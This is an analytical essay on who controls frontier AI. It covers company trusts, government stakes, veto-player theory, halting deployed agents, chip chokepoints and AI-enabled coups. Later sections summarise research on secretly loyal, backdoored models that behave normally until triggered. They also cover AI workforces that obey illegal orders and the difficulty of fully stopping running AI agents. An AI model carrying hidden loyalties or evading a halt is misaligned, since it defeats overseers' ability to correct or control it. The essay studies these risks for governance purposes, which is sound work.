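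OpenAI has taken steps to address this concern. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the business's board. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could probably object that OpenAI was breaking the memorandum if the Foundation's board tried to strip the committee of its power, but Anthropic's trustees have no comparable outside support.

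### Guardians who may not act

Critics of these arrangements doubt that appointed guardians will use their powers when a lot of money is at stake. A trustee who stops a valuable model angers founders, employees and investors, who cannot see the harm that was prevented, while a trustee who stays silent usually faces no complaint. Anthropic has said that trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company, which may favour people who get on well with management. Frazier called the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

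Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's public offering to put more pressure on its unusual structure. A delay that once worried a few private investors can now reduce the share price and employees' savings within hours.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their own seats. The episode is good evidence that a board can have an undisputed right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. It is poor evidence about how guardians respond to a dangerous model, because accounts of the board's motive conflict. Fortune cites reports that safety was part of the reason, but an independent review attributed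 the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

Guardians can also cause trouble by acting. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. A critic named Fried told Fortune that the board's members could damage Unilever as much as they liked and "couldn’t easily be removed". In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections.

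Anthropic's defence is that the trust should work mostly without open conflict. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Directors have more reason to take catastrophic risks seriously if they know that people with no financial stake can remove them, and chief executives may drop plans that such directors would reject. On this view, years without a confrontation could mean that the trust works well.

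They could also mean that the trustees are timid, so the defence needs other evidence, such as the trustees' choice of directors. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. They may be good at recognising a reckless chief executive, but they would need expert help to judge a disputed safety test. Leaving a board seat empty for at least four months is a worse sign, because it weakened the trust's strongest power and the trustees could have filled the seat themselves.

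### Government stakes: income or oversight

Some people want the American public to own part of the AI industry. A public stake can provide a share of the profits, a say in what companies do, or both.

In 2021 Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that focused on income. Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and the fund would distribute money and shares to all adult citizens. If the fund instead kept every share, it would own 22% of a company after ten years and more than half after 28 (1 − 0.975ⁿ after *n* years). A plan designed to provide income could therefore eventually give the fund control of companies, unless the shares had no votes or the fund passed them on.

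The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel also provides income more than oversight. In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue the government almost 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel had already been awarded. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors in most cases. By contrast, the U.S. Steel share gives the government a list of vetoes but no dividends.

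Anthropic has set up a private version of an income stake. It put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, in a Public Benefit Fund, which can support charities or advance the company's mission in other ways. Because Class N shares have no ordinary votes, the fund gives the public no influence over Claude.

A government that both earns income from a company and oversees it has a conflict of interest. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. If the Treasury owned a tenth of a company that size, its stock would be worth $150 billion, and an order that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the Treasury $15 billion on paper. Officials might hesitate to halt the company's model if it were dangerous, or find reasons to halt a competitor's. Separating the roles would reduce this problem. A fund could hold non-voting shares and pay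 out the income, while a different body, with no interest in the share price, could veto specific acts such as moving model weights abroad.

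## What happens when many actors can block

A frontier developer may need its board to approve a release, a cloud company to host the model and a regulator not to intervene. Whether the release goes ahead depends on who has to agree, how far apart their positions are and what happens if they fail to agree. Political scientists developed a theory about this to compare governments.

### Veto players and the status quo

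The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change. In American lawmaking, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the president. In a coalition government, each party is usually a veto player. A veto player may also have other powers, so a board that directs a company counts as one.

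The alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo form the "winset". If the winset is empty, the status quo stays. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict the limits on a model are, where 0 means no limits and 10 means nobody may use it. The developer's board prefers a level of 2, its cloud host 5 and a regulator 8. All three must agree to any change, and each accepts a proposal if it is closer to its preferred level than the current level is.

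If the limits stand at 4, the board accepts only proposals between 0 and 4. The cloud host accepts those between 4 and 6, and the regulator wants something above 4. No proposal suits them all, so the limits stay at 4. If the limits stand at 1, the board accepts anything between 1 and 3. The other two also prefer anything in that range to 1, so all three can agree on any point in it.

Now suppose the limits had to work through the accelerators, so the chip supplier must also agree. It fears strict limits would reduce its sales, and its ideal point is 1. Since it already has exactly what it wants, it rejects every change, and the range from 1 to 3 disappears.

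A new player with an ideal point of 6 would make no difference, because any change that both the board and the regulator prefer also suits everyone between them. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The cloud host is absorbed too, so the outcome would be the same without its veto. Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because ten players who think alike may allow more change than two who disagree. If the three original players had ideal points of 4, 5 and 6, they could move the limits from 1 to anything below 7.

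The actor that makes the proposal, called the "agenda setter", can pick its favourite point in the winset. Starting from 1, the board would propose 2, while the regulator would propose something just under 3. If the winset is empty, it does not matter who proposes. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) traces the difference between proposing and blocking to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes became objects of contempt while they had only a veto and their opponents had executive power.

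### How well the theory does in politics

The European Community gives the theory some support. Until 1987, its governments in practice made laws unanimously, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then let them adopt many laws by a large majority, and within five years they had passed hundreds and completed the single market. The rule change probably helped a great deal, but the governments had signed the Act because they wanted a single market, and that shared goal would have made agreement easier even without the rule change.

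The United States is a harder case. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared power as when one party controlled the presidency and both houses. Tsebelis replies that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so the minority party usually has a veto even under one-party government. This is a fair answer, but it also shows that analysts can easily overlook a veto player until a prediction fails.

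Voting rules can create vetoes by accident. If a nine-member committee needs five votes to act, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. When three members are away, five of the remaining six must agree, so any two of them can block a decision.

### Blocking a release and blocking a shutdown

In the example, the limits started at 1 or 4. Suppose instead that the law bans all use of the model unless the players agree otherwise, so the status quo is 10.

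| Status quo | What players at 2, 5 and 8 can all accept | With a fourth player at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 and 3 | No change |
| 4 | No change | No change |
| 10 | Between 6 and 10 | Between 6 and 10 |

The same three players, with the same preferences, end up with loose limits if the model starts out nearly unrestricted and strict ones if it starts out forbidden. Tsebelis notes that "default outcome" would be a more exact term than "status quo", since what matters is what happens if the players agree on nothing else. He also refuses to call stability good or bad in itself, because vetoes benefit only people who like the status quo.

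Before release, the public cannot use a model by default, and each required consent slows its deployment. Once the model is running, it keeps running by default, so a rule that several bodies must agree to a shutdown protects the model from being shut down, even by a regulator that has found a serious danger.

| Actor | How it might block a release | How it might block a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Orders managers to wait | Refuses to order a halt until somebody compels it |
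| Cloud host | Refuses to run the model, if the developer has no other host | Keeps a readable copy running |
| Chip supplier | Refuses to sell chips that the developer still needs | Usually cannot |
| Regulator | Withholds a required approval | Withholds an order that the others are waiting for |
| Court | Grants an injunction against the developer | Suspends the regulator's order |

How long a court's veto lasts depends partly on whether the ruling rests on a statute or the constitution. Legislators can rewrite a statute if they dislike a judge's interpretation of it, but they cannot undo a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law. In the Anthropic case, Congress could therefore amend the supply chain statute that Judge Lin interpreted, but doing so would not overturn her finding that officials had punished protected speech.

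Tsebelis also expects officials and judges to act more independently when legislators are too divided to overrule them. The June 2026 order against two Claude models fits this pattern, since Congress had passed no law on halting AI and the Commerce Department used its export powers instead. But one episode is weak evidence, and officials might have preferred to use an existing power anyway.

### Why a complete halt needs several actors

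*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems interrupt dangerous machines, explains why AI agents are difficult to shut down completely. Different firms may control the model, the program that carries out its requests, and the machines and electricity that both need. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it.

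If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, the model remains available to other customers, and somebody may restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt logs investigators need. None of these measures takes back a payment or message the agent has already sent.

The EU's AI Act divides the power to halt a high-risk system among the person overseeing it, the deployer, the provider and a public authority. According to Perez, the Act specifies whom each must notify but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. South Korea lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown, but the request may go to another agency, the provider or the user, so it is unclear who must carry it out.

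A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to stop a model after certain incidents. Developers would also have to stay able to comply. One official could then order a halt without first getting others' consent, though the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply a model runs on.

### Choosing the default in advance

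If a rule expires unless everyone renews it, any party can end it by refusing. The EU removed this kind of veto when it made its freeze on Russia's reserves indefinite.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that would enforce rules agreed between countries. If every country had to approve each new set of rules, any of them could halt the whole industry. One option is to accept this so that AI development continues only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Another is to let a set number of countries approve new rules without the rest. A country that rejected the new rules could let its chips fall back on a stricter baseline, which might allow them to run existing models but not to develop new ones.

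This is a clever compromise, because a country that loses its veto still keeps a tolerable default. But according to the proposal itself, major states would probably not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. They would have reason to make chips without the restrictions, and the default would do little to constrain a powerful state that could escape it.

### One dissenter among five

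Tsebelis assumes that analysts know what each player wants. Analysts who don't know can use probabilities instead. Suppose five actors must all consent to a release, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one blocks the release.

Now suppose five companies each have a readable copy of a model's secret weights, and any of them can publish it. If each has an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is also 41%. A single dissenter can decide the outcome under either rule, keeping the model private if everyone must consent to release or making it public if any company can act alone.

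A halt order to five custodians resembles a rule that everyone must consent, because it succeeds only if all five obey. If each independently obeys with 90% probability, all five stop 59% of the time, and the model keeps running somewhere the other 41%.

These figures assume that the actors decide independently, which they often do not. Five cloud companies with business in the United States may all obey an American order because they fear the same fine. The chance that all five stop is 90% if they always make the same choice, and 50% if no two ever disobey on the same occasion. The true figure lies between these two. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of five actors blocks or publishes lies between 10% and 50%.

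### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no copy holder is reckless or selfish, one of them could release a model that all of them would consider harmful if they knew the facts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, and the most optimistic member determines whether the action is taken.

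In the model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus an error. If *F*(*e*) is the probability that an error is at most *e*, then each of *N* people correctly rejects a harmful action with probability *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one person in a group of five would do so about 58% of the time.

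The same problem arises in reverse when any one actor can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from the member with the most pessimistic estimate of what a resolution would do.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, require a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a majority vote. In the example above, a majority of five would make the mistake only about 3% of the time. However, a vote does not stop a copy holder who intends to publish regardless of the result.

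*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that society has often benefited from people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War if he had followed the views of colleagues with the same access. The objection is weaker for model weights, because nobody can recall them after publication, while a company that wrongly holds a model back can release it later. It is stronger for an agent or hospital system already in use, where a mistaken halt may do serious damage immediately.

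### Too many people to pay

Vetoes can also prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term "anticommons" for cases where so many people can exclude others from a resource that it is underused. His best-known example was Moscow in the 1990s, where traders sold goods from kiosks while nearby shops stood empty. Heller blamed the many overlapping rights in each shop.

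Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that other causes explain the kiosks better. Traders found it hard to borrow enough for a shop, and taxes, corruption and organised crime made larger businesses less attractive. They make Moscow a doubtful example, but do not refute the reasoning. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to a developer, and each of five blockers demands $25 million for its consent. The demands total $125 million, so the developer gives up, although all six would have gained if the blockers had asked for $15 million each.

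Copyright could create an anticommons for AI if courts decided that models contain copies of many people's works. If each of a hundred publishers had an independent 1% chance of refusing permission, the chance of at least one refusal would be 63%. A collecting society such as GEMA can reduce this problem by negotiating for all its members.

### Vetoes that fail

An actor that can refuse may still be easy to bypass. In the 1980s, President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a French government he opposed, so its majority passed the same measures through parliament, where he had no veto. Similarly, a developer can move its model if a cloud company refuses to host it. A cloud company that the developer can replace is not a veto player, so such cases are consistent with the theory. But a list of everyone who can refuse will include actors who cannot block the outcome.

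Trades between players are a greater difficulty for the theory. Tsebelis leaves out cases in which a player gives way in return for a favour on another matter, because allowing them would make nearly any outcome possible. But governments and companies often make such trades, as the Commerce Department and Anthropic apparently did before the June order ended.

Threats can turn several apparent vetoes into one. If a cloud company does whatever its government says, requiring the company's consent adds no check beyond requiring the government's. Staff can also force a board to reverse a decision by threatening to resign, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

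*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares controls on nuclear materials, research ethics and exports, and concludes that a veto should be binding, apply while control is still possible and carry automatic penalties. This is sensible advice for releases of model weights, but the paper's claim that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail" is too strong. OpenAI, for example, delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request without a binding order, though perhaps because it feared one.

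Finally, people may not use the powers they have. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where someone could have stopped the system, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of false information or economic harm, and mostly lacked technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The 80% figure is probably too high, because a system that somebody stops in time may never enter a database of harms.

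People with both the authority and the means to stop something sometimes don't. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button. If twenty people had passed, each with an independent 10% chance of pressing it, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 88%. But riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

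## Which form of control becomes political power

Political power is the ability to get others to comply on public matters, such as who governs, what the police enforce or whether a country accepts a trade deal. Someone who stops an escalator has used a veto without gaining any power over other people. Command over an AI model can give someone political power in at least four ways.

An obedient model can replace people who might refuse an order or carry it out half-heartedly. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building, but lawmakers still voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, attributed this partly to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

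A model can also make surveillance cheaper, because it can process far more messages than a secret police force could hire people to read. It can be used to persuade people, for instance if the company behind a popular chatbot tilts its answers before an election. Finally, whoever can withhold a model from a port or hospital that depends on it can demand something in return for access.

Replacement, surveillance and persuasion all require somebody to direct the model, while withholding a service requires only a veto. None of these four is enough alone to give political power. A list of dissidents does little for a government until somebody arrests the people on it, and a threat to withdraw a service fails if the user can replace it within days.

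### Title, because courts and capital follow it

The strongest argument that legal ownership becomes political power is that frontier models go out of date quickly, so lasting command depends on being able to pay for a successor. Investors put up the money because the law gives them a claim on the company and its profits. They will not readily lend billions to a group that has seized servers and may lose them in court. Owners also choose the directors, who hire the engineers and decide which customers to serve. A thief may run stolen weights for years, but will struggle to sell the service to customers such as hospitals, whose lawyers ask where the model came from.

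This argument is strong wherever officials enforce court orders and the owner has time to wait for them. Elsewhere, an owner may have a valid legal claim but be unable to recover the asset, like the lessors whose jets stayed in Russia. Ownership also gives political power only indirectly. A shareholder who earns a fortune from a model can spend it on election campaigns, but needs directors and managers to agree before using the model itself for political ends.

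### Custody, because force can seize what is within reach

Every model runs on machines in a physical location, which the local police can reach sooner than a foreign judge can. A government can find a large data centre, surround it and decide who goes in. It can also detain the engineers who know the passwords, and neither contracts nor encryption can prevent that.

Custody is weaker than this suggests if the seized machines contain only encrypted weights or need parts and staff from the other side. Holding one site also gives no monopoly on a model that exists elsewhere. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that running a single copy takes relatively little computing power, so finding every computer that runs one is extremely difficult. A state that seizes a server hall gains a lot of capacity, which matters for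 watching a whole population, but its opponents may still be able to use the same model on a smaller scale.

### Operational control, because whoever directs the system gets the work done

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most worrying version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation, and their ability to refuse has protected even countries with weak laws. If AI can do their work, a small group or even one person might seize power without them. Davidson and colleagues identify three main risks.

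One way control over AI could become political power is through a workforce of AI systems loyal to the leader of an institution. A head of state could replace civil servants and soldiers with systems that follow the leader's instructions, including illegal ones. The leader would already have the authority to direct these systems, so nobody would need to break into them.

Secret loyalty is another route to political power. A developer's executives, or a foreign agent among its staff, could train a model to behave normally but serve their interests when it mattered. If the company then used this model to build later ones, they might inherit the loyalty. An army could buy, test and deploy one of these models without noticing the loyalty.

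The remaining risk is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in a government might have AI systems that surpass human experts in strategy, hacking or weapons design, while everyone who might resist has only older models. Such a group could plan a coup faster than its opponents could understand what was happening.

This argument concerns AI systems more capable and more widely deployed than today's, and no coup of this kind has taken place. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, so a plotter with a frontier model could plan and spy better but would still need people to hold sites such as television stations. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because it requires only that the AI obey the wrong person, not that it rebel.

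The person who appears to direct a model may not be the one who commands it. A general who writes the system prompt has little command over a secretly disloyal model, while whoever trained it could have a great deal. Operational control is most dangerous when a short period of obedience is enough to seize power. A court can order a ministry to stop using a model, but after a successful coup there may be no independent court to give the order.

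### Veto, because chokepoints discipline everyone else

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a power to block can work across borders. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few well-connected hubs because this is cheaper. A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

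A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. The United States and its allies could watch SWIFT's traffic and exclude Iranian banks. On the internet, the United States could collect vast amounts of data, but in 2019 it had no suitable legal means of making American online companies cut off other countries. The June 2026 letter about Claude suggests that export law may now provide such a means for AI.

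A veto can also influence people who never receive an order. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, officials can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning. Actors other than states can also use a chokepoint. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept in terms of any "actor" that exploits its network position for bargaining advantage, which could include a chipmaker or a cloud company.

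Chips are the most promising chokepoint in AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. The supply chain is also concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making most cutting-edge AI chips on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. Nvidia meets this standard with more than 85% of the AI chip market.

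A government could keep a veto over a chip after its sale. In one design that Sastry and colleagues discuss, each chip carries a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. The restriction would stay with the chip "regardless of who owns it" or where it is, so it would override both title and custody. They call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that hackers, or even an AI system pursuing its own aims, might misuse a remote off switch.

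Other countries can also use chokepoints against the United States. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Fishman, and *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, observes that the United States now has to defend itself against such leverage. An American veto also depends on allies, since ASML is under Dutch jurisdiction.

A state that uses a chokepoint may weaken it. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while they gain more from it than they lose. When the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think American power is in greater danger if allies defect, because allies run important hubs or could build their own. Some allies reacted in this way to the Claude order. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on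 Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that foreign leaders feared arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. Similarly, Ross Douthat argues in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) that Washington will have the on-off switch if whole economies come to run on American models.

### Five questions that decide between them

Each argument is right under some conditions, and five facts about a dispute largely determine which one applies.

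| Question | Who gains from the answer |
|---|---|
| How long does the dispute last? | Over hours, whoever directs the running model. Over years, whoever can pay for and supply its successors |
| Do substitutes exist? | If not, anyone with a veto. If so, the user |
| Does the holder depend on outside supply? | If so, suppliers of keys, parts, staff or new versions |
| Do readable copies exist elsewhere? | If so, whoever has a copy and enough hardware |
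| Do officials obey courts? | If so, owners and regulators. If not, whoever has the machines and the police |

Whether a veto becomes political power probably depends most on whether substitutes are available. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the commentator Michael Aaron Cody points out that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often, so GPT-5.5 was an imperfect substitute, but the order had not removed the ability it was meant to restrict.

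Cody also argues that governments cannot contain software at all. In the 1990s, American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread abroad. By 1996 they had moved most commercial encryption to looser controls, after finding that they could not contain published mathematics. This comparison fits open-weight models well but fits Fable 5 badly, because Anthropic had not released the weights. The order did stop the service, but it could not make the service scarce.

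The importance of outside supply changes over time. A chip veto is nearly useless in the first hour, because the chips running the model are already in place, but it may determine whether someone can train a rival model two years later. An access veto takes effect at once, then weakens as users find alternatives.

### Who wins the customs dispute

In the invented case, a developer in country A owns the model, a cloud company in B stores it, a ministry in C directs it, and a regulator in A forbids the service. The outcome depends on facts the original story left open, so this section fills them in. It assumes that the cloud company can read the model's weights, issues the ministry's credentials and does a lot of business in A, while the ministry has no copy of its own. It also assumes that B's courts work normally, B's government stays neutral, and somewhat weaker open-weight models could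 do the same job.

After one hour, the ministry prevails. The model keeps reading cargo declarations unless someone intervenes, and the cloud company's lawyers are still reviewing the letters. This assumes that only the cloud company can cancel the ministry's credentials. If the developer could cancel them, it would have won within minutes.

After one month, the regulator prevails, even though it never had access to the servers. Suppose the cloud company earns $1 million a month from hosting the ministry's service and $100 million a month from customers in country A. Even a 5% chance of losing one month's business in A has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company ends the service. The developer's contractual right to have the weights deleted gives the company an acceptable justification, but it would have ended the service without one. If the company had no business or assets in A,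 the developer would have to persuade a court in B. Unless the court issued an urgent order within the month, the ministry would still be using the model.

Stopping the model becomes political power over country C only if C gives way on trade. If C's ports lose $5 million for every day without the model, and the ministry needs 60 days to get a replacement working, C faces a loss of $300 million on the day the service stops. It might accept a trade concession that costs less. Thirty days later, only $150 million of the loss is still to come, and by day 60 the regulator has nothing left to offer. More generally, if *c* is the daily loss and *T* is the number of days needed to get a replacement working, the threat is worth at most *c*(*T* − *t*) after *t* days. C might still refuse a concession that costs less than the remaining loss, because giving in once could invite further demands.

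After two years, the ministry has moved to an open-weight model on its own machines and gets its way at its ports. The developer has lost a customer but, subject to its regulator, still decides who may use the original weights, and it has sold newer versions to others. This outcome depends on the ministry being able to hire engineers and buy accelerators. A ban on chip exports from A would make accelerators harder to buy, but a customs service may need only a machine or two, which middlemen could supply. If there were no adequate substitute for the developer's model, the regulator's leverage would last much longer.

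### The same dispute with one fact changed

| Version | One hour | One month | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Ministry | Regulator | Ministry, with another model |
| Encrypted weights | Ministry, unless the program needs the key sooner | Developer and regulator, once the program needs the key | Ministry, with another model |
| Released weights | Ministry | Ministry, if it finds other machines | Ministry |
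| Host state that ignores foreign courts | Ministry | Government of country B | Government of country B, unless the ministry has moved |

If the weights are encrypted and the developer controls the key, the cloud company's business in A no longer matters much. If the developer withholds the key, the model stops the next time its program needs it, even if the cloud company wants to help the ministry. The regulator has to pressure only the developer, which is in its own country. The cloud company can't offer to keep the model running, so it has little to sell to the ministry.

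If the developer has released the weights, it has given up more command over the model than it could have lost in most lawsuits. The regulator can still end the hosted service, but the ministry can download the same model. With capable engineers, the ministry should be able to rent machines from a company with no business in A, or set up its own, within a month. Country A therefore loses nearly all its leverage over C's ports.

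The most surprising change comes when a host state ignores foreign courts. Country B's government had no part in the dispute, but once A's regulator orders a company on B's territory to close a service, B may decide to protect its own authority. It could put guards at the server hall and forbid the company to delete the weights. After a month, neither the owner nor the regulator can get in, and the ministry depends on B's goodwill to keep the model running. B could ask for lower customs duties in return. It would then be using a model it never built, bought or directed to win political concessions.

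B's position could last for years, because a ministry whose service never stopped has less reason to prepare a replacement. But B's model and machines would age, and the cloud company might withdraw its staff to protect its business in A. B could move the model to other hardware if the weights were readable. If they were encrypted, B would probably be left with only the accelerators, which are valuable but would give it no power over C's ports.

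### When dividing command protects people

Suppose C's minister tells the customs service to use the model to delay paper and printing equipment bound for opposition newspapers. If command is divided, the developer may have trained the model to refuse, the cloud company's staff may see the pattern in the logs, and the regulator in A may threaten to end the service. If the ministry had all four forms of command, only its own employees could object, and it might have replaced many of them with the model.

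The same division makes it unclear who is responsible for accidents. If the model approves a container of explosives, the ministry can blame the training, the developer can blame the ministry's prompt, and the cloud company can say it only provides machines. The regulator answers to the people of country A, not to those who live near C's port. Everyone may also wait for somebody else to stop the system, as could happen under the EU's AI Act.

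Sastry and colleagues propose multiparty control, under which large computing jobs would need cryptographic signatures from several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor. This would make it harder for one reckless developer to train a dangerous model. But they recognise that each party with a veto would gain great power over technical progress. Each would also need sensitive information about the training run to use its veto well, and every extra signatory would make it more likely that somebody blocks useful work.

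It therefore makes sense to divide some powers and not others. Several independent people should have to approve any use of AI that could entrench a government, such as putting AI in charge of riot police. If an AI system malfunctions dangerously, one named person should be able to order a halt and be responsible for checking that the system has stopped. A hospital that uses AI also needs a fallback ready before anyone orders a halt.

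Dividing command over a model does little to check a president if all the parties that share it fear the president, and it doesn't protect against exclusive access to a better model. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies and having auditors look for secret loyalties. An opposition party, a court and a newspaper with good models of their own may restrain a government better than a complicated contract for the government's model. But wider access also helps criminals.

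### How much control a government should have

One argument for government control is that it gives a say to people who have none in a company's decisions. Voters can dismiss a government but not a chief executive, and people harmed by a model may never have been its customers. Governments can also require inspections that no rival company or journalist could carry out, which would be particularly useful against secret loyalties. Sastry and colleagues add that rules on how people use models would come too late for the worst risks, because copies of a model are hard to find and may have been stolen. They want regulators to watch development as well, starting with large data centres, which are hard to hide.

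Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes or shared profits. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all of these ideas. He argues that companies find out which technologies work by trying and failing in the market, while a government with a stake would have to choose which firms and applications to support. He also sees a danger to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

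Thierer is right that officials might favour companies the state partly owns, but he treats ownership and control as nearly the same. Non-voting shares would give the state no say over any model, while a small agency with no shares could have far more command if it could withhold chips or if every release needed its approval.

Political abuse is a more serious objection than inefficiency. A head of state already has police, soldiers and prosecutors, and is therefore one of the people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of computing power could help governments suppress dissent and help powerful companies capture their regulators. Even a narrow veto can be unfair. Cody complains that the June order gave OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic. Whether or not anyone intended this, a government that can halt one company's product and spare another's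 can reward its friends.

These dangers differ with the form of control. A government that can only block a model has to find someone else to do its own work, while one that directs a model across the police, the army and the tax office may need hardly anyone's consent. This is a reason to let the state inspect models and veto them in limited cases, with published criteria and quick court review, and to set much stricter limits on replacing officials who can refuse. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing and revisit the controls periodically as technology changes.

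Such safeguards depend on officials obeying the court. If they don't, a limited veto may become an unlimited one, and the state can seize the servers without owning any shares. Private ownership also offers little protection then. Soldiers and engineers who can still refuse orders, and copies of capable models outside the government's reach, would matter more than any statute.
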